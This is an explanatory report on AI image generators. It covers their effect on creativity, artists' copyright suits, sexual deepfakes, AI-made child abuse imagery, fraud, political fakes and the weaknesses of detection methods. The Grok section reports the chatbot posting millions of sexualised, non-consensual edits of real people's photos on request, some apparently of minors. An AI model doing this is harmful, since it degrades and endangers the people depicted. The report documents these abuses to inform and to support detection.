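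Boris Eldagsen entered an AI-generated picture in the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards, won a category and turned down the prize. He said he had entered it to test whether competitions were ready for such images.

### Does it make people more creative?

These examples show that artists can do interesting things with generators, but not how often they do. The best-known larger-scale evidence is *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), in which Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. They compared artists who adopted text-to-image tools with those who didn't, before and after adoption.

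Adopters' output rose by 25%, and viewers became 50% more likely to mark a work as a favourite. Zhou and Lee also compared the subject matter of each work with that of earlier works, and found that the adopters' most novel works became more novel while their average work became less so. In visual style, both became less novel.

The comparison is observational, and artists who chose to adopt the generators may have been about to become more active anyway. A 25% rise in uploads is also less impressive when generating a picture takes seconds, and favourites measure popularity on only one website. The findings on novelty are harder to dismiss. They are consistent with stronger guidance reducing variety, though the study cannot show that guidance is the cause.

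Experiments address the problem of self-selection, though on a much smaller scale. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Some had an image generator, some an image search engine, and some neither. Those with the generator stuck more closely to an example they had seen at the start, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those working without help.

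Artistic skill still seems to matter a little. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues asked 50 professional artists and a matched comparison group to use the same generator to copy a reference picture, then to make something as different from it as possible. The artists did slightly better at both tasks. GPT-4o, prompting the generator by itself, did as well as the human participants at copying and beat even the artists at making something different, though being different from one picture is a narrow test of creativity.

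When image generators run without human guidance, their pictures drift towards cliché. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model describe a picture and another draw the description, and repeated this 100 times in each run. All 700 runs ended in one of about 12 stock scenes, such as a lighthouse in a storm. The models were already old in 2025, and newer ones may stay close to the starting idea for longer.

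The clearest benefits of image generators are greater output and wider access. People who can't draw can now make a picture of what they have in mind, and the tools' popularity suggests that they want to, even if much of the use is only for fun. There is little evidence so far that generators make art as a whole more original.

### What artists object to

Many artists object that developers took their work without asking. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on billions of captioned pictures from the web without seeking the artists' consent or paying them. Developers reply that a model learns general patterns, much as art students learn from museums. The comparison is weaker than it appears, because a student doesn't study billions of pictures and then serve millions of customers.

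Image models mostly learn patterns, but they can also store some of the pictures they were trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 175 million pictures using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found 109 near-copies, a tiny share even though they had looked where copying was most likely.

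A separate complaint is that generators imitate artists' styles. By September 2022, users of early generators had put the name of Greg Rutkowski, a living fantasy painter, in about 93,000 prompts, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso, according to Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review*. Painters have always imitated each other, and copyright generally protects particular works and not styles. But that rule dates from a time when imitation was slow. A human imitator needs years of practice and produces a few pictures a week, while a generator can fill the search results for a living artist's name with imitations in days.

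Lost work is the objection with the clearest numbers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that job posts for image creation on a large freelancing platform fell by 17% relative to posts for manual-intensive work after image generators arrived. The data end in 2023, before generators could produce reliable lettering or keep a character consistent, so they are weak evidence of the effect of current tools. Cheaper pictures also help the small firms and writers who commission them, and some illustrators earn more by working faster, but those gains don't necessarily go to the people who lose commissions.

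### The copyright cases in late 2026

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) counted 139 American copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August. The main question is whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In July, the law professor Contreras (2026) listed three fair-use rulings, which all concerned text and reached different conclusions.

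The artists' case is moving slowly. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, in the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, and later added Runway. In September 2026 the judge postponed a hearing to 29 September 2027. It will cover whether the artists can sue as a class and whether either side can win without a trial. The case has no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) reports that in a similar suit by authors and artists against Google, the two sides have argued over class status but were still waiting for a ruling in October. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes another suit, by a car-photography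 company over at least 100,000 photographs.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. The studios accuse the company of copying their works without permission, but they focus on what users can generate, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains. A recognisable image of Darth Vader is easier to show a jury than a change in a model's weights. Midjourney relies on fair use. According to Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026), it also wants to see how the studios use AI internally, arguing that if they train models on unlicensed works themselves, the practice is normal in the industry. The studios' lawyer called this request a fishing expedition.

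An order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers evidence that outsiders rarely see, a complete copy of the images and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports. Midjourney has asked the court to drop the claim that it is liable for helping its users infringe, citing a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios respond that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

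In the most important recent ruling, on 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use right to train its legal search engine on the summaries of court decisions in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rights-holders' side, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative and created no new expression, so image companies can argue that their case is different. But illustrators can argue, as Thomson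 Reuters did, that the system competes with them, since clients use generated pictures in place of theirs.

Getty Images lost its copyright claim against Stability AI in Britain's High Court in November 2025. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights do not store the photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

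Some rights-holders sell permission to use their work. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes an agreement, announced by Disney, that allows OpenAI's Sora and ChatGPT Images to generate its characters. A company with famous characters can negotiate such terms, but an illustrator whose work makes up one part in a billion of a training set has little bargaining power alone, so the ruling on class status matters greatly to the artists.

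## Fabricated images used for abuse, fraud and political deception

An illustrator can give an image generator one picture of a character and get the same face in a new pose. If the picture shows a classmate or a colleague, the same operation keeps that person's face and generates a scene around it that never happened.

People have forged photographs since the nineteenth century, but a good forgery used to take practice, time and source pictures that matched in angle and light. The targets were mostly famous people, because many photographs of them were available. Now one ordinary photograph and a short typed request can be enough, so anyone with a profile picture is a possible target. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them, has tracked this change since 2023. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), single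 applications now do what used to take several tools. Low-rank adaptation files, which are small files that teach a generator a new subject, have also moved production from specialists to ordinary users.

The evidence is strongest for sexual images, where several organisations handle cases and publish counts. The evidence on fraud is weaker, and the evidence on political deception mostly contradicts the early forecasts.

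### Grok and the photographs on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned the social network X at the end of 2025. Users could ask Grok's X account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Many users had asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

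For *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took those totals from a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

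The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, used a different method and reached a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over 11 days and, with help from AI, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images from that period, this gives about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the people were real or had agreed to the picture, so both are only an approximate guide to the number of violations.

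The figure for children is less certain. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and a person or software also had to estimate the age of everyone shown. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined another 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January, and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the share in the other sample, but it may include images that were not sexual.

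Estimates from partial data were much lower. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, which sells AI detection, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the stream it could observe. The larger estimate averages 190 sexualised images a minute over the whole period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but Grok made it available on a site where the photographs were already posted, and published the results there. For comparison, one of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Conger and colleagues found that people used Grok to target influencers, musicians and actresses, but also women who appeared to be ordinary users. Indicator describes requests that seem meant to degrade more than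 to arouse, such as one to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor.

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later X stopped the account from producing images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, so the public counts exclude an unknown number of images. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.

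### Models of named people, and sites that sell the results

Others make such images with software on their own computers, where no company can see the requests. In 2025 Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the public listings of model-sharing sites for add-on models built to reproduce one identifiable person. They found nearly 35,000, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from international celebrities to people with small followings on social media. It is unclear from the download counts what people made with the models, and some may have wanted harmless pictures of a favourite actor, but many of the listings signalled a sexual purpose.

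Finished images are also sold. On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 domain names belonging to sites that published and sold sexual deepfakes. The office's announcement, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Ali, 2026), reports that the sites depicted about 1,200 people, overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures. This figure comes from prosecutors' investigation of those sites, so it is of little use for estimating how many people deepfake sites depict in total.

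The case began with one complaint from a woman who had found images of herself. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that nobody had been charged when Bragg announced the seizure, and that he acknowledged many similar sites were still running. Seizing a domain name removes a site's address but does not delete its files, and Bragg's office says it will watch for the sites under new names.

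Bragg's office called this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake sites. It may be the largest by number of domains, but an earlier case involved many more people. In June 2026 federal authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). TechSpot reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on one of these sites, which depicted 14,000 people and drew 4 million views a month.

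Celebrities dominate these figures partly because the sites sell pictures of them. Private images sent to one person, or passed around a school, never reach a public site. Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that Bragg also mentioned domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes. Such a threat can work even if nobody publishes the picture.

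Surveys capture some of those cases. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. In an American survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, which the child-protection group Thorn published in 2025, about 6% said they had been targets. Both surveys predate the Grok episode, and they count only people who know about the images.

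### AI-made images of child abuse

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, up from about 7,000 in 2024. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. IWF analysts suspect that offenders switched to video when developers released several open video models in 2025.

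The number of still images then rose again. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) reports that this figure excludes video. The comparison with 2025 slightly exaggerates the rise, since 2025 was a low year for still images and the half-year figure is still below the total for 2024. At the same pace, though, 2026 would end far above both years.

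IWF analysts assess images that they find or that the public reports, and count those they judge to be both AI-generated and within the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The total therefore depends on where analysts look and what people report, as the charity acknowledges. It can't be used to work out how many children are depicted, because offenders sometimes generate large sets of images of the same child, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The count could also miss some AI-generated images. The charity's experts can recognise some images as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened, so they could record an equally realistic image of a child they don't know as a photograph.

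Generated abuse images can harm real people. Offenders use pictures of past abuse to make new ones, so a survivor can appear in scenes that never took place. In December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 202 add-on models on one dark-web forum. Some were built to reproduce known victims, child actors and young sports celebrities. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-made images the IWF assessed that year. Of the AI-made videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos.

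Report Remove, a British service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked or taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least one image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the images in 268 of the 420 reports were illegal, but the fakery is the children's own claim and can mean ordinary editing as well as AI. The service only began asking about fakes in 2025, so some of the rise may come from greater awareness. Even so, the figure is more informative than many larger ones because it counts reports from real children asking for help.

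The American figures show how badly a large total can mislead. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from technology companies and the public. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained nothing that anyone could act on, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Another version of the page from NCMEC leaves them out and gives the total as more than 400,000. These divide as follows:

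| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000+ |
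| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | 133,000+ or 200,000+, depending on the version |

Only about 7,000 reports, less than 2% of the 400,000, describe someone who clearly generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Many of the 145,000 may be just as serious, but the reports don't contain enough information to tell. Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that sent in reports labeled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Police need those labels to decide which cases to investigate first, because an image may show a real child who is in danger now.

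The 400,000 AI-linked reports are still only about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026). NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children who were directly victimised with AI-made images in 2024 and 2025, often by offenders who had access to the child in daily life. In other cases, a stranger asks a child for a nude picture, the child refuses, and the stranger generates one and uses it for blackmail. Refusing to send a picture used to be good protection, but it does not prevent this kind of blackmail.

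### Fraud

Fraudsters use generated images mainly to make a false identity believable. The best-known large loss began in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious until fakes of the officer and several colleagues appeared on a video call, and then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made the fakes from online recordings.

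Still images play a larger part in romance fraud, where the deception lasts for months and the victim wants proof that the other person exists. In January 2025 a French woman told the television channel TF1 that she had lost €830,000 to people posing as the actor Brad Pitt, who had sent her fabricated pictures of him in a hospital bed. Many viewers found the pictures laughable, but they only had to convince one person who already trusted the sender. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance and investment scheme that had taken about US$46 million. Its members sent generated photographs of attractive women and used face-swapping on video calls when victims asked to see them.

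The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported that it received about 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion reported lost to all internet crime. The AI figure gives a sense of scale, but it does not show how much was lost to generated images, because it also covers cloned voices and generated text. It would be too low because it leaves out cases where victims did not notice or report that AI was involved. It may also overstate AI's effect, because it counts the whole loss whenever AI played some part, and many of the same people might have been deceived with stolen photographs instead.

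Generated images can also support fraud that needs no false identity. An employee can generate a restaurant receipt for an expense claim, and a customer can add a crack to a photograph of an intact product and claim a refund. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, said that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figure includes only the fakes it detected. But the trend is plausible, because image generators became able to produce reliable lettering during that year. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned banks that criminals were opening accounts using identity documents with generated photographs.

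### Elections

Many people expected deepfakes to deceive voters on a large scale in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. These concerns were reasonable because generators had just begun to make convincing faces, they cost almost nothing to use, and a fake released the night before a vote leaves no time for a correction.

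Studies of what followed found much less deception. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, which included speeches that campaigns had translated with AI, campaign advertising and obvious satire. They argued that the makers of the deceptive half could have produced something similar without AI at little cost.

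The News Literacy Project, an American education group, catalogued about 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found generative AI in roughly 6%. Mislabelled photographs, old footage and simple edits were far more common. Nicholas Dufour and colleagues, who studied many years of fact-checks, found that generated images became much more frequent from spring 2023, but that real pictures with false captions remained more common. A real photograph of a crowd at a different event is free, immediately available and accurate apart from its caption.

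These counts leave out any deepfakes good enough to pass as real, because fact-checkers can only record fakes that somebody noticed. Single images may have escaped detection this way, but it is hard to believe that a fake that changed an election did, since journalists and opposing campaigns would have had strong reasons to examine it.

Experiments give another reason the forecasts failed. In two studies, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented political scandals to 5,750 Americans. Deepfake videos deceived a substantial minority, but no more than the same scandals did in text or audio. If written lies already work about as well, the supply of realistic fakes does not limit political deception. People mostly believe claims that fit their existing views and come from somebody they trust.

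In the campaign for the 2026 US midterms, some of the most prominent fakes came from official party sources. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying words he had actually said to a reporter in an interview. The video carried a small AI label that a viewer on a phone could easily miss. In November the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican candidate in Georgia, released a video of Senator Jon Ossoff saying words he had never said. In March 2026 the Senate committee published another video, in which a fabricated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appeared to read his old social media posts aloud.

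The White House did something similar in January 2026, when it posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist who had taken part in a protest at a church in Minnesota. The altered version shows her weeping, while her face is calm in the original, which the homeland security secretary had already published. When journalists asked about the change, a White House official replied that the memes would continue.

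The makers of these fakes put their own names on them, which weakens one reassuring interpretation of 2024, that serious political actors would avoid deepfakes because exposure would embarrass them. These few well-known cases don't show whether fakes changed votes or how common they were. The 2024 counts are a poor guide to how convincing fakes can now be, because they predate generators that can edit part of a real photograph and leave the rest unchanged.

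Some political fakes come from ordinary users rather than political strategists. After a federal immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people used AI to remove the agent's mask from pictures of the scene. The mask had hidden the agent's face, so the generator invented one. Users attached a name to the invented face, and strangers then harassed men with that name who had no connection to the shooting.

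### Whether people can tell

Looking closely at an image, as warnings about deepfakes often advise, helps much less now than it did when generators drew hands with six fingers. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to distinguish real faces from faces made by StyleGAN2, a GAN. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

People did somewhat better in a wider test. Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people who played an online quiz. The generated pictures came from several systems, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. Players were right 62% of the time, and did better with pictures of people than with landscapes. Some of the pictures they most often got wrong were unusual but real photographs.

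Training helps people a little in spotting generated faces. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people, including "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. When shown one face at a time, ordinary participants without training identified 31% of the generated faces and super-recognisers 41%. Among other participants, who had five minutes of training on typical flaws such as odd hairlines or too many teeth, the figures were 51% and 64%. The faces came from StyleGAN3, though, and training on one generator's flaws becomes less useful as newer versions no longer produce them.

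Newer systems leave fewer such mistakes. Robin Kramer and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT and DALL·E to make pictures of real people, including film stars, and found that viewers could not reliably tell them from photographs. Knowing the face, or having genuine photographs for comparison, helped only slightly. In early 2026 the video company Runway showed 1,043 people short clips that were either real or made by its Gen-4.5 model. The viewers judged correctly 57% of the time. Runway had a commercial interest in a low score, but the result is consistent with the independent studies.

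Participants in all these experiments were told to look for fakes, which people do not do when scrolling through their phones. But they also lacked the clues that help most in daily life, such as who posted a picture and whether other photographs show the same event.

A modest ability to spot fakes can do harm when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pictures a person sees are generated, and the person judges both real and generated pictures correctly 62% of the time. They will catch 31 fakes but also reject 361 real photographs, nearly 12 for every fake caught. General advice to be suspicious makes this worse because it leads people to reject more real pictures.

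### When real pictures lose their force

Because images can be forged, liars can dismiss real photographic evidence as fake. This becomes easier as the public learns about deepfakes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

Politicians and companies have both cast doubt on real evidence by suggesting it could be AI-generated. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit was AI-made, although thousands of people attended and many filmed it. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's driving software were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify about the recordings.

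Both claims failed because there were other witnesses. The tactic is more dangerous when one picture is the only evidence. Some offenders now claim that genuine images of child abuse are AI-generated, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Investigators then have to prove that the abuse took place before they can use the images, and the child may be the only other witness.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read the politician's denial. When participants had read about the scandal, the denial won back some support and worked better than staying silent or apologising. When they had watched a video of it, the denial had no reliable effect. This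 may change, because the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few voters had seen a convincing generated video.

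## Detecting AI-made images as departures from real photographs

People are poor at telling generated images from photographs, so newsrooms and platforms have good reason to try detection software. Most detectors are classifiers, which developers build by training a network on labeled photographs and generated images. The network learns whatever best separates the two groups, which may be a quirk of one generator or a difference in how the files were saved.

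### Why new generators get past old detectors

*Fleet* (2026) compares how detectors handle old and new generators. The detector SAFE caught every image from ProGAN, a GAN from 2017, but only 0.1% of the images from Google's Nano Banana Pro. Another, PLM, caught 99% of the ProGAN images and none from Nano Banana Pro. Both accepted nearly all real photographs as real, so they would have seemed excellent if tested only on old generators.

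A detector that works on images from one recent generator can also fail on those from another. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports that one detector identified 95% of the scientific figures made by a GPT image model but only 12% of those made by Nano Banana.

File formats can make a detector look better than it is. GenImage, a widely used test collection, stores its photographs as JPEG files and its generated images as PNG files. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a test that looks for traces of a generator's autoencoder, the part that turns a compressed code into pixels. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test appeared to detect 90–97% of the images from Stable Diffusion and its relatives, even when it used an autoencoder unrelated to Stable Diffusion. After the researchers re-saved every image as a JPEG, the figure fell to 16–25%.

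Collecting more training images doesn't reliably solve the problem. *SSAFE* (2026) compares training sets by testing the resulting detectors on recent photographs, including some from new smartphones. A detector trained on 288,000 images correctly identified 65.6% of the photographs as real. One trained on 50,000 images covering 35 generation methods identified only 29.7%. The best detector, trained on a curated set of 10,000 images, identified 98.3%.

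### Treating generated images as anomalies

Some researchers therefore model real photographs and flag whatever departs from them, much as a hospital might model healthy scans. In principle, such a detector could catch images from a generator that nobody has seen before. But *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026) argues that real images are too diverse for their distribution to be modeled. The probability density a model assigns to an image's pixels also depends mainly on smoothness, which generators can easily reproduce.

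Three recent methods instead use DINOv2, a network that cannot generate images. Meta trained it on 142 million unlabelled images to give similar features to different crops and colourings of the same picture. All three methods assume that a disturbance changes these features less for photographs than for generated images, but they differ in what they disturb.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, disturb the image. They picture photographs as lying on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. Slightly blurring or recolouring a photograph moves it along the surface, and DINOv2 has learned to ignore such moves. A generated image lies a little off the surface, so the same change should alter its features more. Their detector, ConV, works as follows:

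1. DINOv2 computes the features of the image.
2. The system makes 20 random variations of the image by changing its geometry, colour or sharpness.
3. DINOv2 computes the features of each variation.
4. The system averages the similarity between the original features and the new ones, and flags the image if the average is low.

ConV distinguished ImageNet photographs from the output of nine research generators with an average AUROC of 87.1%, ranging from 75.3% to 93.0% across generators. Its AUROC was 87.7% on 1,000 frames from OpenAI's video generator Sora. Performance depends heavily on the choice of network. With the smallest version of DINOv2, the ImageNet average was only 62.8%.

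A second version, F-ConV, does estimate a density. Like some factory detectors, it fits a normalizing flow to an image's features instead of its pixels. Training raises the density for photographs and lowers it for generated images. The detector then combines the density with the stability test. Its average AUROC was 93.8%, compared with 93.7% for the best ordinary classifier in the comparison. However, it needs generated images for training, so it loses part of the advantage of modelling photographs alone.

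*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) presents a method that disturbs the network. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would reduce, and DINOv2 should have less of it for photographs, the kind of image it trained on. The method, WePe, adds random noise to the weights in the first 19 of the network's 24 blocks and measures how far the features move. Its score is

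u(x) = 2 − (2/n) Σₖ f(x; θₖ) · f(x; θ)

where f(x; θ) is the feature list with the original weights, scaled to length 1, and θₖ is the kth of n noisy sets of weights. If the original and noisy features have an average similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.10. If the similarity is 0.80, the score is 0.40, which makes the image more suspicious.

WePe's average AUROC on the same nine generators was 88.0%, and fine-tuning on photographs and generated images raised it to 95.6%. The score is a substitute for density, and a high value strictly means that the image is unlike DINOv2's training data. A real image of a microscope slide could also score high.

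The third method, WaRPAD, disturbs the fine detail in an image (Choi, Lee and Lee, 2025, *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*). Cropping and resizing an image changes the differences between neighbouring pixels, and networks such as DINOv2 learn to tolerate these changes by training on many random crops. WaRPAD resizes the image to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels and cuts it into 36 square patches. It then removes a tenth of the fine detail from each patch and compares the patch's features before and after. The score is the average similarity over all the patches, and a low score suggests a generated image.

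WaRPAD's average AUROC was 83.4% on Synthbuster, a benchmark that includes commercial generators. With a smaller rescaled image, it reached 94.6% on GenImage and 93.4% on pictures of bedrooms. The GenImage result may be partly due to the mismatched file formats. The method also depends on the Haar wavelet, which separates fine detail from coarse patterns. Replacing it with some other standard wavelets lowered the Synthbuster score to about 50%, the same as guessing.

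| Detector | What it measures | Density? | Trains on generated images? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConV | Change in features after altering the image | No | No | 87.1% |
| F-ConV | Density of features, plus the same change | Yes | Yes | 93.8% |
| WePe | Change in features after altering the network | No | No | 88.0% |
| WePe, fine-tuned | The same | No | Yes | 95.6% |
| WaRPAD | Change in features after removing fine detail | No | No | 83.4–94.6%, depending on benchmark |

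The nine generators in the ConV and WePe comparison date from 2023 or earlier. Images from newer generators are harder to detect, and WaRPAD failed even on images from DALL-E 3, which dates from 2023. Its AUROC on those images was 42.2%, so it usually rated them as more natural than real photographs. The six rival detectors that Choi and colleagues tested also scored below 50%. Density models failed in the same way on house numbers. Choi and colleagues accept that WaRPAD may become less effective if generators reproduce fine detail faithfully.

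None of the three untrained methods needs an image generator, so progress in generation does little to improve them. A generator can still help detect its own images. AEROBLADE, one of the rivals, rebuilds each image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures the error, which is small for images that came from that autoencoder. It scored 98.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in GenImage, where file formats may again have helped, but only 34.2% on StyleGAN images of bedrooms.

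### Results outside the laboratory

Pictures in circulation have often been compressed, resized and screenshotted several times, which can erase the traces that detectors rely on. *SciFigDetect* reports that the best detector's accuracy on scientific figures fell to about 68–72% when the researchers compressed the images.

In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The detectors' accuracy was 12 to 37 percentage points lower than their averages on two older benchmarks. One detector, PGC, dropped from about 94% to 57% on GPT Image 2. It also labelled as fake 80.6% of the real photographs in the group dominated by natural textures, such as animals and landscapes. The newer generators probably explain only part of the drop, because the researchers also shrank every image to 320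 by 320 pixels and added compression and blur. A detector they trained on half of the collection scored between 88% and 96% on the rest. Retraining therefore works once developers have examples of a generator's output, but until then detectors may mistake its images for photographs.

The best evidence on pictures used to mislead people comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *WildAIGC-Bench* contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, found through news reports and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten detectors that analyse only the picture averaged 58.0% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted), when guessing would give 50%. Each scored 5 to 36 points lower than its own average on eight other benchmarks, and the mean drop was about 21 points. On average, they caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly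 flagged 12% of the photographs.

Some earlier "in the wild" tests were much easier. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes one of them, WildRF, which uses social media images that people had marked with hashtags such as #midjourney or #nofilter. People who label a picture as AI-made are not trying to deceive anyone. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, one detector had a balanced accuracy of 99.4% on WildRF and 60.6% on their own collection.

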